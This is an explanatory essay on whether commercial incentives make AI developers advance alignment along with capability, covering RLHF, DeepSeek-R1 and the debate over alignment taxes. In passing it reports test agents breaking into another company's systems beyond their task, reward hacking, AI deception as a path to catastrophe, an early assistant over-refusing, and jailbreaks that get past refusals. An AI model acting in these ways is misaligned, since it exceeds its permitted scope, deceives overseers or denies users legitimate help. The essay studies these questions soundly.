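# Whether the developer of an early AI system would advance alignment with capability, and whether rivals would copy its methods

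## The question and its terms

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) work on two properties of their systems: capability, which is how well a system can perform tasks, and alignment, which is how far it tries to do what people want. People who worry about very powerful AI usually fear that capability will run ahead. A more hopeful argument starts from the observation that some work improves both properties at once, and it ends in a prediction about how companies will behave. It makes three claims:

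1. Some methods that make a system do what people want also make it more capable.
2. The developer of an early, still limited system therefore has a business reason to extend alignment and capability together.
3. Rivals copy the methods, because without them they would be selling a worse product.

If this happened, ordinary competition would spread alignment through the industry while people could still correct the systems, without anyone needing to be unusually virtuous.

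Each claim could be false even if the others were true. A method might make a chatbot both more obliging and more useful, but its developer might still gain more capability by spending the same money on computers. A developer might extend both properties and keep the method secret. Rivals might copy the part of a method that attracts customers and leave out the part that governs behaviour customers don't see. If no safety method improved performance, companies might still adopt some out of conscience or fear of the law, but that would be a different argument.

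The three claims give a reason to expect alignment to rise. But a more capable system does more damage when it goes wrong, so the level of alignment people need rises too. Even if all three claims are true, they don't establish which rises faster, and much of the dispute is about that.

### What the words mean

Alignment here means how far an AI system tries to do what its developers and users intend, including when nobody can check. For example, a builder who insulates a wall properly, even though plasterboard will soon hide the work, is aligned with the householder. Capability means how well a system can perform tasks when it tries to, just as a builder may or may not know how to insulate a wall. A system can have either quality without the other, as when a skilled builder skimps on the insulation.

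The word "tries" is important in this definition. Many people use "alignment" more loosely, to mean that a system does what its user intends. But users intend their systems to be competent. The maker of a chess program wants it to win, so on the loose definition a program that wins more often is better aligned. So is a chatbot that gives better answers only because its maker bought more computers. Alignment and capability would then go together by definition, which would not reassure anyone worried about a system's aims. Stretching "capability" to cover whatever makes a product more desirable causes the same problem, since alignment then becomes a small part of capability. On the narrower definitions, how far the two overlap is a question of fact. They overlap only partly, since faster chips raise capability without giving a system better aims.

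Alignment has parts that may not advance together. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, distinguishes two of them in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He uses "goal alignment" for whether a system tries to accomplish the goal it is given, and "value alignment" for whether it holds to general principles when its instructions are unclear, its objectives conflict or its situation is unfamiliar. He calls work on goal alignment extremely relevant in practice, but when he speaks of the long-term importance of alignment research he means value alignment. Customers quickly notice when a system ignores their goal, but they have far fewer chances to learn how it would behave in a situation nobody has met yet.

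An early weak system is an AI general enough to do valuable work but unable to overpower human correction. Such a system can still do harm. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents (models that act on computers by themselves) broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Pachocki writes that the agents kept to a limit against manipulating people but took other actions that were outside their task and against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them.

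The alignment tax is the performance, money or time that a developer gives up to make a system aligned. Scaffolding imposes a similar tax on a building firm, which must pay to hire it and loses a morning putting it up. If the crew then works so much faster than it would have from ladders that the job finishes early, the tax is negative. The hopeful argument holds only if at least some alignment methods have a negative tax.

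Most of the systems in question are language models, which developers train in stages. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text. The model acquires grammar, facts and programming languages, but it has learned to continue text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Fine-tuning is further training on material chosen to shape behaviour. The developer supplies examples of good answers or rewards outputs that a judge scores highly, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer. In the alignment work Pachocki describes, developers reward actions that fit a written specification, usually with another AI as the judge, and also try to build on the "aligned" part of what the model absorbed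 in pretraining. A single round of fine-tuning can change both what a model tries to do and how well it does it, so the two are hard to separate in practice.

### Where the argument comes from

The argument has no single author. Parts of it appear in interviews from 2019, when AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, talked to five researchers who were relatively optimistic about advanced AI. Bergal (2020), in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, found that their optimism often rested on the beliefs that AI would develop gradually and that people would fix problems as they found them.

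Adam Gleave, one of the five, gave the interviewers the clearest statement of the commercial version. He expected many valuable applications to require solving some of the problems that safety researchers care about. He said developers had already discovered how hard it is to write down by hand exactly what a system should aim for, and had turned towards having systems learn from human behaviour instead. As AI progressed, they would have to solve broader versions of the same problem. But Gleave did not think commercial incentives would be enough. He thought the research community was drawn to flashy results, and doubted that it would put much effort into reliability until it came under strong external or commercial pressure.

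Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, put more weight on the researchers themselves. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, recorded on 6 August 2019, he argued that if AI systems improve gradually, they will fail in survivable ways before they can fail in ways that kill everyone, and researchers will learn from the survivable failures. His main example was deception. He could hardly imagine AI causing extinction without deceiving people, and he would be very surprised if no weaker system had been caught deceiving people earlier. He expected researchers to correct the underlying fault rather than just patch the symptom and release the system again. His evidence for this was modest. After people noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly, a large body of research on fairness followed. Companies kept deploying the systems in the meantime,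 and Shah thought they were right to do so because the benefits outweighed the unfairness.

Shah put the chance that things would go well without extra effort from people like himself at 80 to 90%, then at "more like 90%", though he complained that the number felt far too confident. The estimate covers only one existential risk from AI, which is human extinction caused by AI systems that pursue goals other than ours. It assumes that the AI safety field disappears but its existing work remains, and that conscientious AI researchers still notice and correct failures, so it does not estimate what would happen if nobody cared about safety. It is also his figure before adjusting for the opinions of other researchers.

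The figure depends heavily on gradual development, by which Shah meant development without jumps. An AI twice as capable as a human, followed by one three times and then four times as capable, would count as gradual even if the steps came quickly. If AI instead went from below human level to vastly above it within a week, he put the chance of "doom" at about 70% or more, but said he endorsed that number even less than the others.

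Shah also doubted that competition would push developers to build stronger systems despite safety failures. Extinction would harm the winner of a race as much as the loser, and he saw no point at which one side could say it had won. In his account, developers are careful because they do not want to die, whereas in the commercial, three-claim argument they are careful because careful work sells.

OpenAI endorsed the argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a February 2023 statement on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI systems generally smarter than humans. The company wrote that progress on safety and on capabilities often has to come together, that it is a false dichotomy to discuss them separately, and that its best safety work had come from its most capable models. It cited the shift from the first version of GPT-3, a language model, to InstructGPT and ChatGPT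 as an early example of increasingly aligned models. It also planned to release a series of less powerful systems and learn from each, to reduce the number of situations in which people have only one chance to get things right. OpenAI added the condition that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress has to increase, but did not say how to measure either.

### The case against

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had shown a draft of the statement to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation long pessimistic about controlling advanced AI. Soares later presented his remarks alongside the draft and the published text in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*. The sentence about the ratio, in the passage on safety and capabilities, appears only in the final version. Soares's overall impression was that Altman had reworded the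 text to leave room for more views but had not engaged with the arguments enough to change his own.

Soares agreed that safety and capability are often connected, but he wrote that capability had traditionally run far ahead of alignment. If capability progress stopped in 2023, there would still be many years' worth of alignment work to do, such as understanding what goes on inside the models. If developers kept to the current ratio of alignment to capability progress, or even a slightly better one, "we die". He also denied that the connection obliges anyone to advance both. He argued that researchers can concentrate on alignment and keep private whatever would help capability.

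Soares also did not believe that releasing a series of weak systems protects against problems that allow only one attempt, because he expected sharp changes largely unrelated to a company's release schedule. He guessed that early AGIs could gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, whereas Shah had said he would be surprised if the first human-level AI gave its owner anything close to that. Most of their other differences follow from this one. Lessons from one system carry over to the next if power grows in small steps, but if it jumps, those lessons come from systems unlike the one that matters. Altman later cut a passage from the draft that referred to OpenAI's approach to alignment research. Soares had commented on it that the idea basically fails unless the early systems are "already very aligned".

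Bergal described a related disagreement over motives. She had the impression that MIRI's researchers expect people to have incentives to "hack around" a fault and redeploy, while Shah expects them to fix it. She suggested looking at how technologists had handled software faults when fixing them conflicted with short-term profit, and said economists or sociologists might be better placed than safety researchers to judge such claims.

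Much of the criticism reflects distrust of promises about the future. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares OpenAI's statement to an imaginary one in which ExxonMobil promises to do everything environmentalists ask once climate change becomes a real threat.

Some critics go further and hold that laboratories drop safety aims whenever these conflict with capability. On this view, the employees are sincere and the safety projects are real, but the projects survive because they use few resources, and when one threatens the company's position, the company finds a reason to set it aside. These critics cite OpenAI's Superalignment team, which they say never received the computing power it was promised. People who defend safety work inside the laboratories answer that these are shorter of time than of computing power. A company may object to delaying a release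 and still give a safety team 5% of its computing power, which is a great deal in absolute terms. The critics reply that they would expect laboratories to keep safety work that never delays anything.

This harsher view is compatible with much of the hopeful argument. A company that cares only about its position would still adopt every alignment method with a negative tax, and its rivals would still copy them. The two sides disagree about methods with a positive tax, and about whether those with a negative tax are enough.

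By 2026 few people disputed that progress on alignment and capability overlapped, even among those worried about the outcome. Pachocki calls concrete progress on alignment "very intertwined" with general AI progress, citing RLHF, but he warns that alignment which carries over to new situations may not improve fast enough to outstrip intelligence. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models are also more aligned on several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 essay from inside the AI company Anthropic, is more hopeful. Its author thinks people need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, but concedes that the work so far has been "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce.

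The question is practical in 2026 because developers already use their own models to build the next ones. According to the same essay, Anthropic's model Claude writes almost all of the research code on the company's alignment team. Pachocki expects the systems of the next few years to increasingly drive their own development, so a fault in one model's alignment could affect how its successor is made.

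## How training on human feedback raises capability

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual example of a method that makes a system both more obliging and more capable. It suits tasks where people can recognise a good answer but could not write a rule for producing one. For example, almost anyone can read two letters and say which is more helpful. RLHF turns many such judgments into a score that a computer can train against.

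### The method step by step

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps, hiring about 40 contractors as labellers.

The labellers first wrote demonstrations, which are good answers to prompts (the text that a user gives the model). The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, using the same next-word prediction as in pretraining.

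Writing good answers is slow, and imitation alone doesn't teach a model that one acceptable answer is better than another. So the researchers next collected comparisons. For each of about 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine answers, most of them from the model trained on demonstrations. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The researchers used the pairs to train a reward model, a second language model that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, the reward. For each pair, training reduces this quantity:

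loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

Here r is the reward for each answer, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. The σ term is the probability that the reward model assigns to the labeller's choice. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the rejected one 0, that probability is 88% and the loss is about 0.13. If the scores are reversed, the probability is 12% and the loss is about 2.13, so training pushes the two scores towards the labeller's order. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score would not change it.

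A reward model can't be much more consistent than the labellers it learns from. In a study by Ouyang and colleagues, labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of pairs. The reward models predicted 72% of the choices made by labellers who had contributed training data, and about 70% of those made by new labellers.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No labeller has to read these answers, so training can use far more of them than people could score.

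The reward model is only an approximation of the labellers, though, and training can find odd text that scores highly and that people would dislike. The researchers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which in this case is the one trained on demonstrations:

objective = expected reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Here it is the average, over the answers the trained model gives, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes the model for moving away from its old probabilities.

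### Why the training favours answers the model could already give

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and the starting model gives the good one 10% of the time. The good answer has a reward of 2, the poor one has a reward of 0, and β is 1. If training changes nothing, the expected reward is 0.2 and there is no penalty. If training makes the model give the good answer every time, the reward is 2 but the penalty is 2.3, for a total of −0.3. The total is highest, at about 0.49, when the model gives the good answer about 45% of the time.

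The general rule is that the best trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(reward/β)

The objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the trained model and the model that this rule describes. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models match, so training can do no better than match the rule. In the example, the good answer's weight becomes 0.1 × e², or about 0.74, while the poor answer's stays at 0.9. The good answer's share is therefore 0.74 out of 1.64, or 45%. If β falls to 0.5, the penalty for drifting is smaller, so the good answer's weight rises to about 5.46 and its share to about 86%.

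The rule multiplies each answer's starting probability, so an answer that starts at zero stays at zero however large its reward. Training of this kind makes good answers that the model might already have given more common. Researchers call this elicitation, which means bringing out an ability a model already has rather than adding a new one. In the example, the model gained no fact or skill, but a user who asks once now gets the good answer more than four times as often.

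The rule is an idealisation. Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, so the size of the probability matters. With β at 0.5, an answer that starts at one in a million would rise only to about one in 18,000. In theory, a smaller β could raise it much further, but training can reward only the answers the model produces, and the model may never produce that one. The rule also treats every prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. Training on one problem can make a good answer to another more likely, so the rule doesn't prove that reinforcement learning can never add an ability.

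A pretrained model has many abilities that training on human feedback can elicit. Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a request, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 treated the request as part of a list and added three more story assignments. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned with human feedback, wrote the story. More than 96% of the fine-tuning data was in English, so InstructGPT's French came almost entirely from pretraining, and fine-tuning had taught it to carry out requests. The researchers chose the prompt to illustrate this point, and they note that GPT-3 could do such tasks if prompted carefully enough.

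Strictly speaking, this was a gain in alignment, because GPT-3 already had the capability but did not apply it to customers' requests. Customers can't use an ability that the system doesn't apply, though, so to them the tuned model is better, and that is enough for the commercial argument.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic measured

OpenAI gave different models prompts that its customers had sent, and labellers compared the answers. They preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. That figure fell to 71% when Ouyang and colleagues put carefully written examples before each GPT-3 prompt, so good prompting alone closed part of the gap. Labellers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

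These results show which answers people preferred, and people may prefer an answer for its style, but some of InstructGPT's improvement was in substance. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Because InstructGPT was more obedient, its output was also much more toxic than GPT-3's when a prompt asked for toxic text.

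The gain took little computing compared with pretraining. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is 24 hours at a thousand trillion operations a second). Training on demonstrations took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2% of the pretraining figure. This leaves out the labellers' wages and the experimental runs. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was then a better investment than training a larger model. This conclusion is the second claim of the hopeful argument, and it comes from a developer assessing its own product.

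There was still an alignment tax, because after reinforcement learning the model did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), including reading comprehension and translation from French to English. The researchers reduced the losses by mixing pretraining into the last step, so that each update also rewarded the model for predicting ordinary text. This raised the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, above GPT-3's and didn't reduce the labellers' preference for the model. Scores on two reading tests and translation stayed somewhat below GPT-3's. Raising β worked less well, because it greatly reduced the reward and never fully restored the reading scores. The researchers cared about the losses because an alignment tax gives people a reason to use a model that is less aligned but better at the task.

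Anthropic found that whether training on human feedback lowers a model's performance depends on the model's size. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models at seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and tested them on knowledge, common sense and reading. Models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters did worse after the training, in some cases much worse. The two largest, with 13 billion and 52 billion, did better than before on questions given without examples, and about as well as before when the test included a few worked examples.

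That second result is what we would expect from elicitation. Worked examples show a pretrained model what kind of text to produce, which leaves little for the training to add. The same thing happened with programming. RLHF on ordinary conversation improved the large models' scores on short Python tasks, even though the feedback contained hardly any code. But Bai and colleagues got slightly better scores by giving the original model a prompt with a couple of code examples. The drop in the small models' scores is harder to interpret. Almost all the comparisons were between answers written by 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward model may have been less accurate at scoring the clumsier text that small models write.

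Training for harmlessness did conflict with usefulness. Crowdworkers supplied separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a reward model trained on only one did worse than chance on the other. Early versions of the assistant recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to too much training on harmlessness, since a model can score well on harmlessness by refusing everything, and they partly fixed it by using more helpfulness prompts. Larger reward models handled the conflict better. The researchers concluded that there was little reason to release a large model without alignment training, but their "alignment bonus" came from a mixture weighted toward helpfulness.

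The cleanest comparison of exam performance is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On multiple-choice questions from a range of academic and professional exams, GPT-4 averaged 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after it. The prompts included worked examples with explanations, which showed even the untuned model what to do. With that help, RLHF added almost nothing, and OpenAI attributed the exam abilities mainly to pretraining.

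RLHF did change how GPT-4 used what it had learned. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular falsehoods, rose a good deal, though OpenAI had not checked whether the RLHF data contained any of the test's questions. But GPT-4 was highly calibrated after pretraining and much less so after the later training. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% are correct. The multiplying rule is a likely explanation for the decline, because it raises an answer's probability according to the reward, so the probability no longer measures only how likely the answer is to be right. This makes the model's confidence less useful to people who rely on it, and exam averages don't measure that effect.

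### Replacing the judge with a checker

The reinforcement-learning step can use any program that scores answers in place of a reward model. For mathematics or code, a program can often check whether the answer is correct. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and by 2025 it had become the standard way to train reasoning models, which write out their working, called a chain of thought, before the answer.

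*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a training method from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers started from a pretrained model, without first training it on demonstrations, and gave it questions in mathematics, programming and logic. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program rewarded answers that matched the known solution or, for code, passed tests. It gave a further reward for putting the reasoning between the required markers.

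An algorithm called group relative policy optimisation then compared each answer with the other 15. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose, leaving the marker reward aside, that four answers are right and earn 1 while twelve are wrong and earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

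DeepSeek kept the penalty for drift but made it weak, with a β of 0.001. Every 400 steps it replaced the starting model in the formula with the latest version, so small gains could build up. In the two-answer example with β at 1, training to the optimum would take the good answer from 10% to 45%, and resetting the starting point and training again would take it to 86%.

The result, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students. Its answers grew longer during training, and it began to check earlier steps and try other methods, although nobody had given it examples of either. The improvement in score required no human ratings of the answers and was much larger than the 0.3 points that GPT-4 gained from RLHF on its exams.

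R1-Zero was also unpleasant to use. It mixed English and Chinese within one answer, its reasoning was hard to read, and it was weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore built a second model, R1, in stages, and published scores after each one:

| Stage | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | IF-Eval (following instructions) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
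| R1 after examples of readable reasoning | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| after reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| after fine-tuning on mixed examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| after final reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

Mathematics scores improved most in training with the checker, while instruction following and ratings from a judge improved mainly in the other stages. These two kinds of improvement could conflict. The stage that taught readable reasoning left the mathematics score almost 19 points below R1-Zero's, and it took more reinforcement learning to recover the points. Guo and colleagues also found that a reward for keeping to one language slightly lowered performance. They kept the reward because people prefer answers they can read, so a commercial developer knowingly accepted a small alignment tax.

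DeepSeek brought back reward models only at the end, using preference rewards for the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. It had avoided them for reasoning because long training against a reward model tends to end in reward hacking, where the score rises but the work doesn't improve. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, attributes this order to the fragility of early reasoning skills, which the checker must establish before a developer can safely add a less reliable reward. The preferences no longer came directly from people, because DeepSeek had its earlier model V3 judge the 66,000 pairs of answers used to train the helpfulness reward model.

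The technique began as a way to convey what people want. It now produces large gains in capability with a reward that carries almost no information about what people want beyond a correct answer. Guo and colleagues rated R1's built-in safety as moderate and warned that better reasoning makes a dangerous plan more workable if a user gets past the model's refusals.

### The dispute over new abilities

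A rise from 15.6% to 77.9% may not reflect a new ability, because the model might have solved the same problems before training if given more attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* with a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts.

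Which of two models scores higher can depend on how many attempts they get at each problem. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves one 5% of the time and the other 1% of the time, while the trained model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 3%. With 256 attempts, if one success is enough to count a problem as solved, the base model averages about 96% and the trained model 50%.

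Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other researchers had trained on mathematics using verifiable rewards, and ran similar comparisons for code and for questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when each model had only a few attempts per problem. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts.

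A model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer by luck, so the researchers read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems. Of the 25 hard school-level problems it had solved at least once, it had reasoned soundly at least once on 24. On AIME, the same was true of five of six problems, excluding one unclear case. They also found that the base models already gave reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. They concluded that the training makes a model find its existing solutions more efficiently but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, widened that range because the stronger model supplied reasoning that the weaker one lacked.

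Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek partly agree. They write of "novel reasoning capabilities", but conclude that pretrained models already have great potential for reasoning and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power unlock it. The base model was pretrained on a large amount of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. They think this is why it could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select.

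*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) offers evidence on the other side. It argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base if the trainer uses a curriculum, controlling the order or difficulty of the material. A plausible mechanism is that easier problems make the steps of a harder one more likely. Suppose a problem needs three uncommon steps, and the base model has a 1% chance of producing each. Although it can produce every step, it would combine them into a full solution only one time in a million, so training on the problem directly would almost never produce a success to reward. If training on easier problems first raises the chance of each step to 50%, the full solution appears about one time in eight, often enough for the model to start learning from the hard problem.

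An older result also suggests that narrowing isn't inevitable. When Bai and colleagues gave their 52-billion-parameter programming models up to 100 attempts at each task, the version with RLHF stayed ahead of the original at every number of attempts tested. They had wondered whether RLHF teaches new skills or concentrates a model on part of its existing behaviour, a question they called "subtle, perhaps ill-defined".

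Whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities is ill-defined, because the answer depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. Given enough attempts, random typing would solve any problem, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. They defend limits of 128 or 1,024 as practical. But a model that is right once in 1,024 attempts is useful only to someone who can pick out the right attempt, and a person who could do that for a legal question would hardly need the model. The base model's hidden ability is real when a program can check the work, but using it takes hundreds of times more attempts. If nothing can check the work, reinforcement learning may determine whether the model is useful enough to be a product.

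Yue and colleagues studied models far smaller than DeepSeek's, which has 671 billion parameters, and they limit their conclusion to current methods. They think more training, better exploration and practice over many steps with tools or an environment might produce new reasoning. Their results are good evidence that much of the early gain came from elicitation, but weaker evidence about what longer training of larger models can do.

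The dispute matters to the hopeful argument because it affects where further capability comes from. If the training only elicits abilities the base model already has, the base model limits how capable the system can become. A developer who wants more capability must then improve pretraining, which doesn't by itself improve a system's aims. If the training also adds abilities, the developer can gain capability by finding harder problems with checkable answers. Neither approach requires a better account of what people want.

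### How much of this came from safety research

RLHF might support the hopeful argument in two ways. If safety researchers invented a method that industry would have missed, then alignment work can produce capability as a by-product. If industry would have found it anyway, safety research deserves less credit, but the case that commercial incentives lead developers to alignment methods is stronger.

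There is a good case that the version of human-feedback training that worked came from safety research. InstructGPT was a project of OpenAI's alignment team. Ouyang and colleagues present it as part of a programme to align AI with human intentions, and they valued RLHF partly because several proposals for controlling systems smarter than people use it as a component. Researchers had first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, then on summarising text, before anyone applied it to a general assistant.

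But other researchers were working on similar methods. Several groups had already used human feedback as a reward in translation and dialogue. Google's LaMDA, a conversational model, learned from people's ratings by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. Two other projects, FLAN and T0, fine-tuned models on large collections of existing language tasks rewritten as instructions. Ouyang and colleagues point out that companies that deploy machine learning commonly fine-tune on human data, though usually to make a product do one job well.

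Labellers preferred InstructGPT to versions of GPT-3 trained on the FLAN and T0 data nearly 80% of the time. One reason was that those collections favour tasks that are easy to mark, such as classification and answering questions, which made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for. Any company with customers could have noticed that and collected better examples. GPT-3 trained on demonstrations alone already beat a well-prompted GPT-3. Comparisons and reinforcement learning improved it further, and labellers chose the finished model over the demonstrations-only model 73% of the time. Without the alignment team, companies would probably still have built useful assistants by training on demonstrations, and ChatGPT might have succeeded commercially with a somewhat worse model. The reward model is the step they could most easily have missed for a while.

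The case for crediting safety research with reasoning models is weaker. DeepSeek's algorithm simplifies PPO, which developers were already using on language models because of RLHF, and it keeps the same penalty for drift. But reinforcement learning against an automatic score is older than RLHF on language models, and it had already produced programs that played Atari games and Go at or above human level. A developer who wanted a model to be better at mathematics had an obvious reason to try it, even without an interest in alignment. Safety researchers probably made reasoning models arrive sooner by making reinforcement learning on language models routine, but nobody has shown how much sooner.

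## What other safety methods cost or add

Developers have many safety methods besides RLHF, and RLHF may be unusual in paying for itself. Part of the difficulty in finding out is that people use "alignment tax" for at least three things. A reader separated them in a comment on *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 essay by AE Studio, a company that does alignment research:

- the extra difficulty of building the nearest safe advanced AI rather than the nearest dangerous one, where "nearest" means easiest to reach with current technology
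- the extra difficulty we should expect in building the advanced AI that people are likely to build, if it has to be safe
- the average amount by which alignment work reduces the usefulness of AI

The average effect can be negative while the other two remain positive. Suppose a dangerous advanced AI would take 100 units of work and a safe one 130. Alignment researchers then invent a training method that saves 10 units on either project, so the average tax is negative. But the dangerous AI now takes 90 units and the safe one 120, which is still 30 more. If there is an 80% chance that developers build the dangerous one, the expected work is 96 units, and insisting on safety adds 24, the same as before the invention.

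A company chooses its methods based on how they affect its own product. Whether the world gets safe AI depends more on the 30-unit gap, and a method narrows that gap only if it helps safe projects more than dangerous ones.

### The case for a negative tax

AE Studio argued that a negative alignment tax would be better than a tax of zero. Discussions of the tax often treat zero as the best possible result, because a developer would then have no reason to deploy an unaligned system. AE Studio thinks the commercial pressure to build more capable AI is practically impossible to resist, so it wants safety methods that companies must adopt to keep up. Its main example was RLHF. It also cited OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which did four times better on a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals). AE Studio credited this to rewarding each step of the model's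 reasoning. It had no measurements for the ideas that excited it most, such as building something like empathy into AI systems.

AE Studio had also surveyed more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might also advance capabilities, and about 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive. The respondents had expected their colleagues to be more hostile to capability work. Most of this group therefore rejects the strictest view, but they don't necessarily expect a negative tax, since someone can think a line of research is worth its side effects and still expect the resulting method to carry a tax.

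Another reader of the essay replied that a method that can serve both capability and safety still has a tax when a developer uses it only for safety. The reader's example was a system that thinks through the consequences of an action before taking it. It can check whether the action will work, whether it is ethical, or both. Checking both takes slightly longer than checking only whether the action will work, so the safety check has a small positive tax even though the general technique adds capability. The reader also expected that if the judges in RLHF ignored harmlessness and rewarded only helpfulness, the model would lose no capability and might gain some. The conflict that Bai and colleagues found between training for helpfulness and training for harmlessness fits this view.

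AE Studio answered that some methods can merely be used for either alignment or capability, while others, including RLHF, improve capability as part of how they work. That seems right for the part of RLHF that teaches a model to carry out requests, but less convincing for the part that teaches it to refuse them.

Even when alignment spending improves performance, it has a positive tax if the laboratory knows a cheaper way to get the same improvement. InstructGPT avoided this tax because its training took so little computing compared with pretraining, but few studies of other methods compare their cost with that of alternative ways to improve performance.

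AE Studio's 2025 sequel, *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI*, lists ten papers as examples of alignment giving a competitive advantage. Some fit well, such as one in which a small model corrected a larger model's answers and made them more helpful, harmless and honest at once. Others are about solving more mathematics problems or searching for better plans, and it is hard to see why they count as alignment methods. One commenter asked whether a government that subsidised alignment could tell when a company was presenting capability work as safety work.

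### Safety training for reasoning models

Reasoning models are a harder test than chatbots, because safety training can damage the long chains of thought that make them good at mathematics. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured this damage in s1.1-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. Other researchers had made the model by fine-tuning an ordinary assistant on worked reasoning, which raised its average on three mathematics and science benchmarks from 40.8% to 63.4%. This fine-tuning, which was for capability alone, also raised the share of harmful questions that it answered harmfully from 16.7% to 60.4%. Anyone who wanted to release the model would first have to repair its safety.

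Huang and colleagues tried two repairs, each with 1,000 harmful questions and five passes through the data. The DirectRefusal examples gave a short, fixed piece of reasoning and then a refusal. They cut harmful answers to 0.8%, but the benchmark average fell to 32.5%, below that of the original assistant. The SafeChain examples contained long reasoning written by a DeepSeek model. They left the average at 56.3% but harmful answers at 30.8%. The main sacrifice was performance, since each repair took 15 minutes or less on eight processors.

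Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but its size varied a good deal. A reasoning model from DeepSeek lost only one point on GPQA, a test of hard science questions, after training on SafeChain, though its rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model lost eight points and became no safer. They suspected that the DeepSeek model lost so little because the SafeChain text resembled the model's own.

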